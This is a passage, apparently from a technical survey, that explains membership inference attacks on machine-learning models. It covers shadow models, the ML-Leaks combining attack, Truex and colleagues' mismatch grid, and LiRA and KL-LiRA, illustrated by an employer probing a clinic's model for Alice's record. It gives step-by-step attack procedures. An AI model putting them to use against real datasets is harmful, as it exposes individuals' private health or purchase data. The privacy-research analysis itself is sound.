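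One of the 12 attributes, the portion of the data used for training, directly concerns membership. Oh and colleagues trained each network on the full set of digit images, one of two halves, or one of four quarters. The metamodel identified which of these seven portions a network had been trained on 90% of the time. This is membership inference for thousands of images at once, but it was easier because the metamodel had been trained on other networks that used exactly the same portions.

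Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the answers. It averaged 39.5%, little better than guessing, with only the most likely digit for each image. A ranking of all ten digits, without probabilities, brought it back to 69.7%. Withholding confidence scores while still ranking the classes therefore does very little to hide the network.

The metamodel also has to learn from networks that resemble the black box, a weakness it shares with shadow models. Oh and colleagues tested this by leaving some kinds of network out of its training. With the designed images, a metamodel trained only on networks with two or three layers of each type kept 81% of its advantage over guessing on the remaining attributes when the black boxes had four. When both the optimization algorithm and the batch size were unfamiliar, it kept 70%. *DREAM* (2024) extends the approach to black boxes whose training data the attacker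 doesn't know, but one of its collections, with 13,000 models, still took about 45 days of processor time.

An attacker whose victim trained its model in-house can use a metamodel to narrow down the type of shadow model to build. This could be more practical if he only needs a coarse answer, such as the model's architecture family. Oh and colleagues used only 19 ready-made image classifiers from five architecture families, and with 100 queries they identified an unfamiliar classifier's family 90.4% of the time.

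More recent work has applied the idea to language models. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the width of the internal layers in 32 open models with an average error of 23%, using only the probability of each word-piece that a model produced. For models with billions of parameters, this required more than 200 billion word-pieces of text. Picking a model out from a list of known ones takes far less text. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this with 92.5% accuracy among 94 candidates, using forty one-word answers.

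### What Google discloses today

Automatic selection has become more common since Google closed the Prediction API on April 30, 2018. In *How good are machine learning clouds?* (2024), Jiang, Wei and colleagues compared the major clouds at two points five years apart. They describe a move from services that trained models with simple tuning to services that can also automatically prepare data, select features, choose a model and combine several models into one.

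Google's current service for tabular data is much less opaque than the one it replaced, and customers can inspect each step. According to Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML*, the service searches over neural networks and boosted trees (sequences of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it). It trains a model for every architecture it considers, retrains the best ones (roughly ten, depending on the customer's training budget) on different parts of the data, and combines them into a final model.

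According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers can also restrict the search to one type of model, fix some of the hyperparameters, or skip the search and reuse the results of an earlier run. Google Cloud also documents the logs customers get afterwards, which list the type and hyperparameters of every model in the final combination, including the depth and number of trees or the number and size of a network's layers. The documented list omits the learning rate and how long each network trained, both of which can affect overfitting. Google deletes the logs after 30 days by default.

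This changes the position of a same-service attacker, although no published experiment seems to have tested how much. He can now read in his own logs what the service chose for his shadow data, which customers of the Prediction API could not do. He still doesn't know what it chose for the clinic, because those logs are in the clinic's account. An abrupt switch from a straight boundary to a curved one also seems less likely than in 2017, because both types of model are non-linear and the final model is a blend. The blend may still differ between his data and the clinic's, or between a large training budget and a small one.

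The controls let him hedge by training some shadow models as neural networks and others as boosted trees, in case the clinic's model is mostly one or the other. He could instead pay for one search and reuse its result for all his shadow models. That would be cheaper, but if the clinic's search had produced a different result, all his shadow models would be wrong in the same way.

Google seems to disclose less about its image models. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* lists image classification and object detection among the tasks that customers can still automate, though the company closed the equivalent services for text and video in 2025. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* says that the algorithm and training methods depend on the type of data and the use case. A customer who had trained several object detectors asked on Google's developer forum what kind of model the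 service had used (*Can I see the models vertex AI AutoML has used to train my model?*). A reply pointed to the general model details page, and another user complained that the question was still unanswered. One thread is weak evidence, but if it is typical, an attacker who buys image classifiers as shadow models knows roughly as little about them as a Prediction API customer did in 2017.

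## Two 2018 tests with shadow models of the wrong type

An attacker's shadow models are of the wrong type if he can't use the victim's service, or if the service picks a different classifier for his data. In 2018, two research groups measured how much this weakens the attack, mostly with models trained on their own machines. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues found that a shadow model with the wrong algorithm did poorly, but that combining several algorithms worked well. Truex and colleagues concluded that the shadow model's type doesn't have to match the victim's. The two groups' results conflict much less than these conclusions suggest.

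### One shadow model with the wrong settings

Salem and colleagues removed the assumptions of the original attack one at a time. In that attack, Shokri and colleagues had trained many shadow models and a separate attack model for each class. Salem and colleagues trained one shadow model and one attack model, a small neural network whose only input is the three highest confidence scores, sorted from high to low. Sorting removes the link between each score and its class, so the same attack model works on victims with entirely different classes.

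On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95. An attack with ten shadow models and 100 attack models had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. The victim was badly overfitted, with accuracy 78 percentage points higher on its training images than on new ones.

They repeated the attack on Google's Prediction API, training both the victim and the single shadow model there. On the purchase data with 100 classes, precision was 0.90 and recall 0.89, slightly better than the 0.89 and 0.86 they got on their own machines. An attacker who uses the victim's service might therefore need to buy only one shadow model instead of 20. On the location data, precision was 0.89, far above the 0.678 that Shokri and colleagues reported for the same service. Details of the attack or the data split can evidently change the result a lot, so small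 differences between papers mean little.

Salem and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows the victim is a neural network but not how its owner configured it. On their own machines, they halved the shadow model's batch size, number of hidden units and regularization strength, and then doubled them instead. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members, calculated from the precision and recall on a balanced test.

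| Shadow model's settings | Precision | Recall | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim's | 0.89 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Halved | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Doubled | 0.82 | 0.80 | 18% |

The drop in precision from halving the settings could be chance, because another run in the same paper with matching settings also had a precision of 0.86. Doubling the settings raised false alarms by about two thirds, which is more than the drop in precision suggests.

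The test left out the number of passes over the training data, which strongly affects overfitting. *Membership-Doctor* later tested this for image classifiers. Against a victim trained for 100 passes, a shadow model trained for 100 gave an attack accuracy of 0.850, and one trained for 40 gave 0.848. A neural network seems to be a good shadow for another neural network even if several settings are wrong, at least on average accuracy.

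### The combining attack

Salem and colleagues next dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's algorithm. They tried a shadow model of a different type from the victim's, such as a random forest against a neural network. They describe the results as "not very promising" and give no figures.

A likely reason is that different algorithms produce different ranges of confidence scores, so a threshold learned from the shadow models is wrong for the victim. A random forest's confidence in a class is roughly the share of its trees that predict that class, so it might give its training records a top score of about 0.6 and new records about 0.2. An attack model trained on these outputs would label every record "in" against a neural network that returns 0.99 for members and 0.7 for non-members.

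To get around this, they devised the combining attack:

1. The attacker trains several shadow models on the same records, each with a different algorithm.
2. He queries each of them with its training records and with held-back ones.
3. He stacks all the outputs into one training set. Each record now appears once per algorithm, with the same label of "in" or "out" each time.
4. He trains a single attack model on the whole set and applies it to the victim.

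Salem and colleagues assume that one of the attacker's algorithms is also the victim's, which they consider realistic because the number of classifier types is limited. They tested the attack on the 100-class purchase data with a neural network, a random forest of 1,000 trees and logistic regression, using each in turn as the victim.

| Victim | Precision: matching shadow | Precision: combining attack | Recall: matching shadow | Recall: combining attack |
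|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Not knowing the algorithm did not weaken the attack against the neural network or logistic regression. Against the random forest, the attack with a matching shadow model made almost no mistakes, while the combining attack wrongly flagged about 6% of non-members as members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about one in seven of the combining attack's "in" verdicts would be correct. So when the victim is the random forest, the most exposed of the three, knowing the algorithm could determine whether the employer can trust a verdict about Alice.

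Pooling the outputs probably causes this loss. The attack model receives three scores and no indication of which algorithm produced them. With the invented numbers above, a top score of 0.65 might come from a forest trained on the record or from a neural network that wasn't.

All three victims used an algorithm that the attacker had also used, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all his guesses are wrong. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this on language models in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*. They took ten models built on the transformer, the standard design, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one on three collections of text. They then trained one attack model on all 30 combinations. It reached an AUC of 0.936 to 0.972 against three models with other designs, compared with an average of 0.908 against unfamiliar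 transformers.

Making the training set more varied helped more than making it larger. With the same total number of examples, an attack model trained on 30 combinations of model and text reached an AUC of 0.860 on combinations it had not seen, while one trained on a single combination reached 0.796. Ilić and colleagues suggest that a varied training set filters out the quirks of individual models. This supports the idea behind the combining attack, but their attacker also needs a copy of the victim from before fine-tuning, and all their models learned by minimizing the same kind of loss, unlike a forest and a neural network.

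### Shadow data from another source

In the tests so far, the attacker's records come from the same population as the victim's. Salem and colleagues also dropped this assumption, in what they call the data transferring attack. The attacker trains his shadow model on any dataset he has, on any subject. The shadow model no longer imitates the victim's predictions and only provides examples of how confidence scores differ between records a model has trained on and records it hasn't.

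The attack sometimes worked well even when the shadow model's training data was of a different kind from the victim's. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against the CIFAR-100 victim, almost the same as one trained on similar photographs. Against a victim trained on newsgroup posts, a shadow model trained on ten-class shopping data had a precision of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for one trained on newsgroup posts. These results are selected from a grid of all pairs of datasets, and some pairs failed. An attacker with no labelled members would have to choose a dataset without knowing which ones work.

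The mismatch weakened the attack more clearly on Google's service. When the researchers attacked the purchase model with a shadow model trained on location data, precision fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and recall from 0.89 to 0.78. Those figures imply that the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members doubled, from about 10% to about 20%. When they attacked the location model with a shadow model trained on purchase data, precision fell only from 0.89 to 0.87.

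To see why the attack worked for some pairs of datasets, Salem and colleagues plotted the top three scores of members and non-members from both datasets together. For CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts, the members of both datasets formed one cluster and the non-members formed another, with a single boundary between them. For handwritten digits and the ten-class purchase data, where the attack failed, there were no clear clusters.

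The common pattern may simply be very high confidence on training records. Salem and colleagues also tested an attack with no shadow model, which classifies a record as a member if the victim's highest score exceeds a threshold. Its AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets, but no single threshold worked on all of them, so an attacker still needs a way to choose one.

In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a milder problem, random noise in the shadow data. They used logistic regression for every model and scaled all features to between 0 and 1. On 50-class purchase data, adding noise of up to 1 to the shadow records only lowered the attack's accuracy from 88.5% to 87.7%, while the same noise in the records being tested lowered it to 62.4%. On photographs, noise in the shadow data lowered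 accuracy more, from 67.5% to 56.6%. For the employer, mistakes in Alice's own details would matter more than flaws in his shadow data.

Stand-in data can also lack any examples of the class being queried, as might happen if the employer had no records of a rare cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) tests LiRA in this situation. A shadow model gives no confidence to a class it has never seen, so any confidence from the victim looks like a sign of membership, and LiRA produces more false alarms. In the test, it did no better than a much weaker attack that uses one threshold for every class. The attack in *ML-Leaks* avoids this problem because it ignores class labels, but it also can't adjust for records that are easy or hard to classify.

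The same unevenness appears in newer models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses a language model's internals. Without labelled examples from the victim's subject area, the attack's AUC fell only from 0.878 to 0.858, but the share of members it found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 27.4% to 19.5%. An attack that used only attention patterns, the weights a model puts on other words when processing each word, performed close to guessing. Whether an attack carries over therefore depends partly on which outputs it uses.

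### Four model types in every combination

Truex and colleagues tested mismatched algorithms much more thoroughly. They used decision trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes, and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which classifies a record by a vote among the five training records most similar to it. They tested all 64 combinations of these four types as victim, shadow and attack model on seven datasets: Adult, MNIST, the ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10, and purchase data with 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes.

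The next table shows the attack's accuracy against decision trees trained on CIFAR-10. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give 50%.

| Attack model | Decision-tree shadow | k-NN shadow | Logistic-regression shadow | Naive Bayes shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.44% | 85.64% | 60.48% | 65.78% |
| k-NN | 89.96% | 81.55% | 89.07% | 61.10% |
| Logistic regression | 90.37% | 90.11% | 88.81% | 66.98% |
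| Naive Bayes | 90.42% | 89.86% | 90.52% | 63.71% |

The choice of attack model made almost no difference with a decision-tree shadow, but it changed accuracy by 30 percentage points with a logistic-regression shadow. With the logistic-regression shadow, a decision tree as the attack model reached 60.48% accuracy, and naive Bayes reached 90.52%, the highest in the table. Naive Bayes did poorly as a shadow model, with accuracy never above 67%.

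On five of the seven datasets, the most accurate combination used a shadow of a different type from the victim. Truex and colleagues take this as evidence that the types need not match. But the best combination was at most 0.16 percentage points more accurate than an attack that used the victim's type throughout. With 64 combinations, a margin that small could easily be luck. The result is at least as good a reason to match the victim's type whenever the attacker can.

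### What a shadow model has to show

Truex and colleagues argue that a shadow model of the wrong type can work because it only has to show how a decision boundary changes when one record is added to the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the shadow model should reproduce the victim's behaviour, and therefore its decision boundary. But two models with quite different boundaries could still change in similar ways when a record is added.

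How far one added record moves the boundary depends on the algorithm. Suppose 300 of the clinic's 1,000 patients with a certain outcome had a fever. Adding a record for Alice, who had the same outcome and a fever, raises a naive Bayes model's estimate of the fever rate for that outcome from 30% to 30.07%. Her other symptoms cause similarly small shifts, so the model's prediction for her is almost the same whether or not it trained on her record.

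If Alice has an unusual combination of symptoms, a decision tree may grow a branch just for her and then predict her outcome with complete confidence. Without her record, the tree would send her down a branch grown for other patients and could easily get her outcome wrong. A k-NN model is somewhere in between, because if Alice is in its training data, she is her own nearest neighbour and supplies one of the five votes.

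The next table shows how accurate the attack was when the victim, shadow and attack model were all of the same type.

| Model type | Adult | CIFAR-10 | Purchases, 20 classes | Purchases, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 59.89% | 90.37% | 88.98% | 95.74% |
| Logistic regression | 50.17% | 67.40% | 80.50% | 90.23% |
| k-NN | 51.22% | 68.32% | 55.92% | 62.19% |
| Naive Bayes | 50.18% | 50.01% | 51.29% | 57.61% |

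Naive Bayes leaked a little on the data with 100 classes. This fits the explanation, because more classes mean fewer records in each, so one shopper shifts the estimates further. Truex and colleagues similarly argue that, in general, a single record is more likely to move the boundary between classes when there are more classes or when the records within a class differ more. More classes divide the space of possible records into smaller regions, and varied records are harder to fit with a simple boundary.

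They also suggest that a service could choose naive Bayes over decision trees as a defence. This would work only for customers whose task naive Bayes handles well, and the table doesn't show how accurate the victims were at their own tasks.

Judging by its results, the attack on decision trees was probably simpler than it looks. On CIFAR-10, it had a precision of 83.94% and an accuracy of about 90.4%. On a balanced test, this is possible only if the attack found almost every member and wrongly flagged about 19% of non-members. The same calculation gives a recall of about 100% on all seven datasets.

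A decision tree grown until it classifies every training record correctly returns full confidence in nearly all its answers, so the only clue to membership is whether the answer is right. The attack model then has to learn little more than that a record is probably a member if the victim is confident in the correct class. The crude attack analysed by Yeom and colleagues would treat such a tree in the same way. An attack model could learn this rule from shadow models of several types.

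The same idea may explain the failure at 60.48%. A decision tree used as the attack model splits the range of scores into many small intervals to fit the outputs of the logistic-regression shadow. The victim's all-or-nothing scores may fall in an interval for which that shadow provided few examples, so the tree's predictions there could be arbitrary. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are more likely to learn that higher confidence in the correct class generally indicates membership, a trend that still holds for extreme scores. Truex and colleagues did not test this explanation.

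Despite the 90% accuracy, a 19% false-alarm rate means that if one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 5% of the "in" verdicts would be correct, even with the best combination of models.

### How far the attacks transfer

Truex and colleagues call the attack models "largely transferable". Their main evidence is how much accuracy varies when they fix the type of one of the three models. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points with the victim's type fixed, 12.3 with the shadow model's type fixed and 13.7 with the attack model's type fixed. They conclude that the choice of shadow and attack model matters comparatively little.

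These figures show that the victim's type matters most, but the attacker can't choose the victim, so the comparison doesn't show whether his own choices matter. The 6.4 is also an average over four types of victim. The standard deviation was only 0.2 points for naive Bayes victims, against which every combination was close to guessing, and about 12 points for decision-tree victims.

Averaging the published CIFAR-10 results over the four attack models gives a clearer picture of what each shadow contributes.

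| Victim | Decision-tree shadow | k-NN shadow | Logistic-regression shadow | Naive Bayes shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.3% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| k-NN | 53.1% | 69.0% | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| Logistic regression | 51.3% | 62.3% | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 50.4% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

For each of the three victim models that leaked, a shadow model of the same type worked best. Logistic-regression shadows usually worked against decision trees, but decision-tree shadows were almost useless against logistic regression. With two of the four attack models, they gave an accuracy of 50.0%, the same as an attack that gives every record the same answer.

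An attacker who doesn't know the victim's type can't tell which cell of this table applies to his attack. After a real attack, he also can't check whether his accuracy was 90% or 60%, because he has no labelled members to test against. In their 2019 follow-up, Truex and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective attack "can be a challenging task". They reprint the results for decision-tree victims on the 20-class purchase data, where accuracy ranged from 66% to 89%, and argue that the threat remains serious even when the attacker chooses badly. That is fair for decision trees trained on this data, but not for the logistic-regression victim on CIFAR-10, where a bad choice made the attack no better than guessing.

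If the attacker has good stand-in data, he could still improve his odds by training practice victims of every type on his own computer, attacking them with every combination of shadow and attack model, and keeping the one that does reasonably well against all of them. On CIFAR-10, a k-NN shadow with logistic regression as the attack model would have been a good choice. It reached 90.1% against decision trees, 69.9% against k-NN and 64.3% against logistic regression, each within 3.3 points of the best combination for that victim. This choice is based on the finished results for one dataset, so it may not be the best elsewhere, and his tests can't cover an algorithm he hasn't thought of.

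### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The failure that Salem and colleagues mention and the successes that Truex and colleagues emphasize involve opposite mismatches. Salem and colleagues describe using a random forest, which consists of decision trees, as the shadow model for a neural network. Truex and colleagues did not use neural networks as victims, but logistic regression is the closest of their four model types, since it also produces graded confidences from weighted sums. Their attack on logistic regression also failed when the shadow model was a decision tree. Most of the successes they emphasize have decision trees as victims, which leak so plainly that many types of shadow model work.

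The comparison isn't exact, because a forest of 1,000 trees gives graded scores, unlike a single fully grown tree, and Salem and colleagues published no figures for the mismatched attack. But the *ML-Leaks* results don't contradict the grid from Truex and colleagues, and both groups arrived at the same advice. Truex and colleagues recommend mixing model types when the victim's is unknown, so that the attacker doesn't capture only one kind of behaviour, and Salem and colleagues tested this approach with the combining attack.

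The successful transfers between unrelated datasets in *ML-Leaks* also fit, because they were from one neural network to another. The shadow trained on newsgroup posts had a different architecture from the victim trained on photographs, but both were the kind of model that makes very confident predictions on its training data. *Membership-Doctor* found the same with larger image networks, where replacing a matching shadow with a smaller network from the same family lowered the attack's accuracy only from 0.954 to 0.947.

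Other researchers found larger drops in attack performance when the mismatch was between neural network architectures. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) and *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) both report that attacks work best when the architectures match. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) finds that large architectural differences can sharply reduce precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

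These results suggest that a matching algorithm is useful to an attacker who can use the victim's service mainly because it protects him from choosing a bad shadow model. If the victim is a decision tree, he might do just as well with a lucky choice of shadow model on his own computer. If it is logistic regression, the wrong shadow model could make the attack fail completely. With the service he doesn't have to guess, provided that it picks the same algorithm for his data as it did for the clinic's.

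The attack with decision-tree shadow models failed against logistic regression, but accuracy figures can't show whether it ranked members wrongly or only used the wrong threshold. If only the threshold was wrong, an attacker with a better one could still have exploited the leak.

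## Guessing the victim's training settings: the 2025 hyperparameter study

An attacker who has correctly guessed the victim's model type still has to choose the settings for his shadow models. Two common ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and the batch size, which is the number of records used in each step. In the *ML-Leaks* experiments, choosing the wrong settings lowered the attack's precision by only a few percentage points on a balanced test.

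Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how the shadow models' training settings affect the attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the attacker must be nearly certain before calling anyone a member. When every shadow model was tuned for accuracy, which is the obvious way to choose the settings, the attack found only a quarter as many members as it did with the victim's real settings. It found about as many as with the real settings when the attacker chose the settings that made the shadow models' outputs best match the victim's.

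### How LiRA judges one record

In the attack that Shokri and colleagues designed, every record of a given class faces the same attack model. This is crude, because a confidence of 0.97 may be routine for a textbook case and suspiciously high for a patient whose outcome is hard to predict. LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, sets a separate standard for each record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that include Alice's record and half on data that don't.
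2. He queries each shadow model with her record and notes p, its confidence in her true class.
3. He converts each p to log(p/(1 − p)), called the logit. Confidences bunch up just below 1, and this spreads them out: 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The converted scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. He calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the models trained with her record, and does the same for the models trained without it. This gives him an "in" curve and an "out" curve for Alice alone.
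5. He queries the victim, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio. If it exceeds his membership threshold, he declares her a member.

Suppose the clinic's model returns 0.97 for Alice, which is a logit of 3.48. If her "in" curve has a mean of 4, her "out" curve has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the score is about 19 times as likely for a model trained on her record as for one that wasn't.

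Badly chosen settings can spoil this calculation in two ways. If the attacker trains his shadow models too long, the means might be 6 and 3.5 instead, and the same answer from the clinic would look about 24 times as likely for a model that never saw her record as for one that did. The means might also be right but the curves too wide. If the standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.4, and the answer provides almost no evidence.

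The attacker can reuse one set of shadow models for many people. If he trains each model on a random half of a large pool of records, each record will be in about half of the training sets. But he needs the records before he starts training. For people he hears about later, he can use a weaker version of LiRA that has only the "out" curve and checks whether the victim's score is unusually high for a non-member.

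Carlini and colleagues briefly tested shadow models trained differently from the victim and found that LiRA works best when the architectures match, as Pradhan and colleagues note. It remained an open question how an attacker should choose hyperparameters without knowing the victim's.

### Three attackers with different knowledge

The victims in the 2025 study were image networks trained on large public collections and fine-tuned on small private ones. An organisation with only a few hundred images might well build a classifier this way. Pradhan and colleagues used two public networks, a ResNet, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of an image, and a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. They trained either a new last layer alone or that layer plus small added components. The private data were 50 or 100 photographs per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100,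 so the training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 images.

The 2025 study chose each victim's learning rate and batch size with an automated search. The search trained 20 versions of the model on 70% of the private data and kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on the other 30%. It could try any learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.01 and any batch size from 10 up to the whole dataset. The number of passes over the data was fixed at 40.

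Pradhan and colleagues then attacked the victims with 128 shadow models each, or 64 for those with the added components. They considered three attackers. The first knows the victim's architecture and hyperparameters and can run LiRA in its usual form. The second knows the architecture but not the hyperparameters, and the third knows neither. Even the third has data from the right population and knows which settings the owner would have tuned and over what range, and so is better informed than most outsiders would be.

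### Tuning for accuracy or for resemblance

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training settings can search for settings himself. In what Pradhan and colleagues call ACC-LiRA, he searches separately for each shadow dataset and trains each shadow model with the settings that make it most accurate. This seems sensible, since the victim's owner presumably wanted an accurate model too.

Their alternative, KL-LiRA, uses the victim's answers to choose a single group of settings for all the shadow models:

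1. The attacker runs the search on a few of his shadow datasets. Each search yields one candidate, a learning rate paired with a batch size.
2. He trains one or more shadow models with each candidate.
3. He queries each of these models with its own training records, queries the victim with the same records, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores from each.
4. He measures how far each candidate's distribution is from the victim's and keeps the closest candidate.
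5. He trains all his remaining shadow models with those settings and runs LiRA as usual.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If the victim's scores have mean μᵥ and standard deviation σᵥ, and the shadow model's have mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, it is

½ × [(μₛ − μᵥ)²/σₛ² + σᵥ²/σₛ² − ln(σᵥ²/σₛ²) − 1].

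Suppose the victim's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate produces a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so its divergence is ½ × (0.033 + 0.826 + 0.191 − 1), or about 0.025. Another produces a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because a high learning rate makes the model overfit more. Its divergence is ½ × (1.778 + 0.444 + 0.811 − 1), or about 1.02, so the attacker keeps the first candidate.

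The formula penalizes a deviation that is too large more than one that is too small. A candidate with the right mean but half the victim's deviation scores 0.81, while one with twice the deviation scores 0.32. The formula also uses only a mean and a deviation, so two different combinations of settings could score equally well. That may not matter for LiRA, because the attacker needs the settings only to train shadow models that behave like the victim.

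### Results when the architecture is known

The next table compares the three attacks. The last column gives the share of members each attack found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, relative to LiRA with the victim's real settings and averaged over the experiments.

| Attack | How the attacker gets the settings | Models to train | Members found, relative to LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Knows the victim's | 128 | 100% |
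| KL-LiRA | Matches the victim's outputs | 447 | About 100% |
| ACC-LiRA | Tunes each shadow model for accuracy | 2,560 | 25% |

The numbers of models come from the study's cost formulas. ACC-LiRA trains 20 versions of each of 128 shadow models, or 2,560 in all. For KL-LiRA, let C be the number of candidates, T the number of versions each search trains, N the number of models trained per candidate for the comparison, and M the final number of shadow models. The total is

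(C × T) + C × (N − 1) + M − N.

In a test on one type of victim, 16 candidates with one model each were enough to match a far more exhaustive search. With C = 16, T = 20, N = 1 and M = 128, the total is 320 + 0 + 128 − 1 = 447 models. The less effective attack therefore also requires training nearly six times as many models. Elsewhere, Pradhan and colleagues estimate that an attack with 256 shadow models requires at least 1,000 models in total, although their formula gives 575 with the same C, T and N.

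KL-LiRA nearly matched LiRA on average, but not in every experiment. Against the ResNet fine-tuned on 50 images per class, KL-LiRA found 88% as many members as LiRA. The victims' owners had also tuned only two settings. When the attacker had to guess the number of training passes as well, anywhere from 1 to 200, KL-LiRA did much worse. Pradhan and colleagues give its true-positive rate as "0.62× lower", which could mean that it kept 62% of its former rate or that it lost 62%. In either case, hiding a third setting lowered the rate far more than hiding the first two, and real pipelines have many more than three.

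ACC-LiRA's result also varied with the victim model. Against a different ResNet, pretrained on a smaller public collection, all three attacks found more members, and ACC-LiRA came fairly close to the other two. Against a vision transformer, one of the harder victims, it still found more members at low false-positive rates than three attacks that train no shadow models, including the simple confidence threshold from *ML-Leaks*. Shadow models with poorly matched settings can therefore be better than none.

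The methods ranked the same way on a small network trained from scratch on handwritten digits. KL-LiRA matched LiRA at low false-positive rates, and ACC-LiRA found fewer members. So the result may not be specific to fine-tuning, but one small network is weak evidence about models trained from scratch in general.

A more serious limitation is that Pradhan and colleagues drew the victim's training set and all the shadow datasets from one pool. They included each image with a probability of one half, so about half of each shadow dataset consisted of the victim's own training images. To do the same, the employer would need every record in the clinic's upload, mixed with a similar number of others. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well KL-LiRA would work with separate data.

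KL-LiRA compares a shadow model's scores on its own training records with the victim's scores on the same records. In these experiments, the victim had also trained on about half of them. If the attacker's data were entirely separate, the victim would have trained on none of these records and its scores would be lower, so the comparison could favour settings that overfit too little. The attacker could avoid this by comparing the two models on records that neither has trained on.

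### Why accurate shadow models made a poor attack

Pradhan and colleagues found that the "in" and "out" curves were much wider under ACC-LiRA than under either of the other attacks. They suspect this is because each shadow model had different settings. One might have a learning rate that leaves it unsure about every image and another a rate that makes it very confident, so their scores for the same image would differ widely whether or not they had trained on it. ACC-LiRA's settings were also often far from the victim's, whereas KL-LiRA's learning rate was similar to the victim's.

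Suppose half the shadow models give Alice scores averaging 2 and the other half give her scores averaging 6, purely because the two halves used different learning rates. If the variance within each half is 1, the variance over all the models is 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who knew which learning rate the clinic's model had used could discard the half trained with the other rate, reducing the variance from 5 to 1.

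The victims' settings came from the same kind of search that ACC-LiRA used, run on the same kind of data, so its shadow models were produced in much the same way as the victim. The attack found few members because this process gives variable results, and repeating it only shows an attacker what victims are like in general. KL-LiRA also uses the victim's outputs to work out what that particular victim is like.

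Variety among shadow models is still useful when it comes from the training data, because the attacker needs to know how much Alice's score depends on who else is in the training set. Variation in the settings only makes that harder to measure. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* tried to make extra shadow models with little computation by randomly deleting some of the weights of existing ones. When the deletions made the score distributions overlap less with the victim's, LiRA became weaker. Gentler deletions kept the distributions similar, but the extra models were too similar to the originals to add much. LiRA worked best when every shadow model had its own random selection of training records.

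### What this implies for a service that tunes itself

No one appears to have run KL-LiRA or ACC-LiRA on a commercial training service, so what follows is an inference. A service that searches for the best settings for each upload tunes every shadow model separately, much as ACC-LiRA does, and it tuned the victim separately too. An attacker who uses the same service therefore gets the same search but may not get the victim's settings. In this study, an attacker without those settings missed three quarters of the members he could have found with them.

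Fixed defaults like Amazon ML's in 2017 would avoid this problem, unless the clinic had changed them. If the service searches for settings automatically, the attacker's loss would depend on how consistently the search picks similar ones. The study's searches covered five orders of magnitude in the learning rate, used only 20 trials, and often judged accuracy on a few hundred images, so luck must have played a large part. A commercial search on tens of thousands of records might settle on nearly the same settings each time. If the attacker's own shadow models differ little in their reported settings, or in their confidence on new records, tuning each model separately is probably doing him little harm.

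If they differ a lot, he could adapt KL-LiRA to the service. On Google's tabular service, where customers can reuse an earlier search, he could buy 16 searches on different samples, find the one whose model gives answers most like the clinic's, and reuse that search for all his other shadow models. This would probably also cost less than 128 searches. On a service that requires a fresh search for each model, his only option would be to buy more shadow models than he needs and discard those that don't resemble the victim.

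### The cost of a wrong architecture

Matching the victim's outputs helped much less when the attacker had the wrong architecture. When Pradhan and colleagues built the shadow models on a different network from the victim's, ACC-LiRA and KL-LiRA lost nearly 93% of their true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An attack that found 10% of members with the right architecture would find about 0.7% with the wrong one, compared with 0.1% for guessing. KL-LiRA still found 75% more members than ACC-LiRA, a much smaller lead than it had with the right architecture.

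This loss is far larger than the one *Membership-Doctor* reported for a smaller network from the victim's own family, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Part of the gap arises because that figure was average accuracy. A ResNet and a vision transformer also differ much more than a large and a small version of one design, and here they had come from separate public training runs. The 93% is probably close to the worst case for image classifiers. An attacker avoids this loss if the service offers only one architecture for a task, or a short list he can try in turn, even if the service varies the learning rate.

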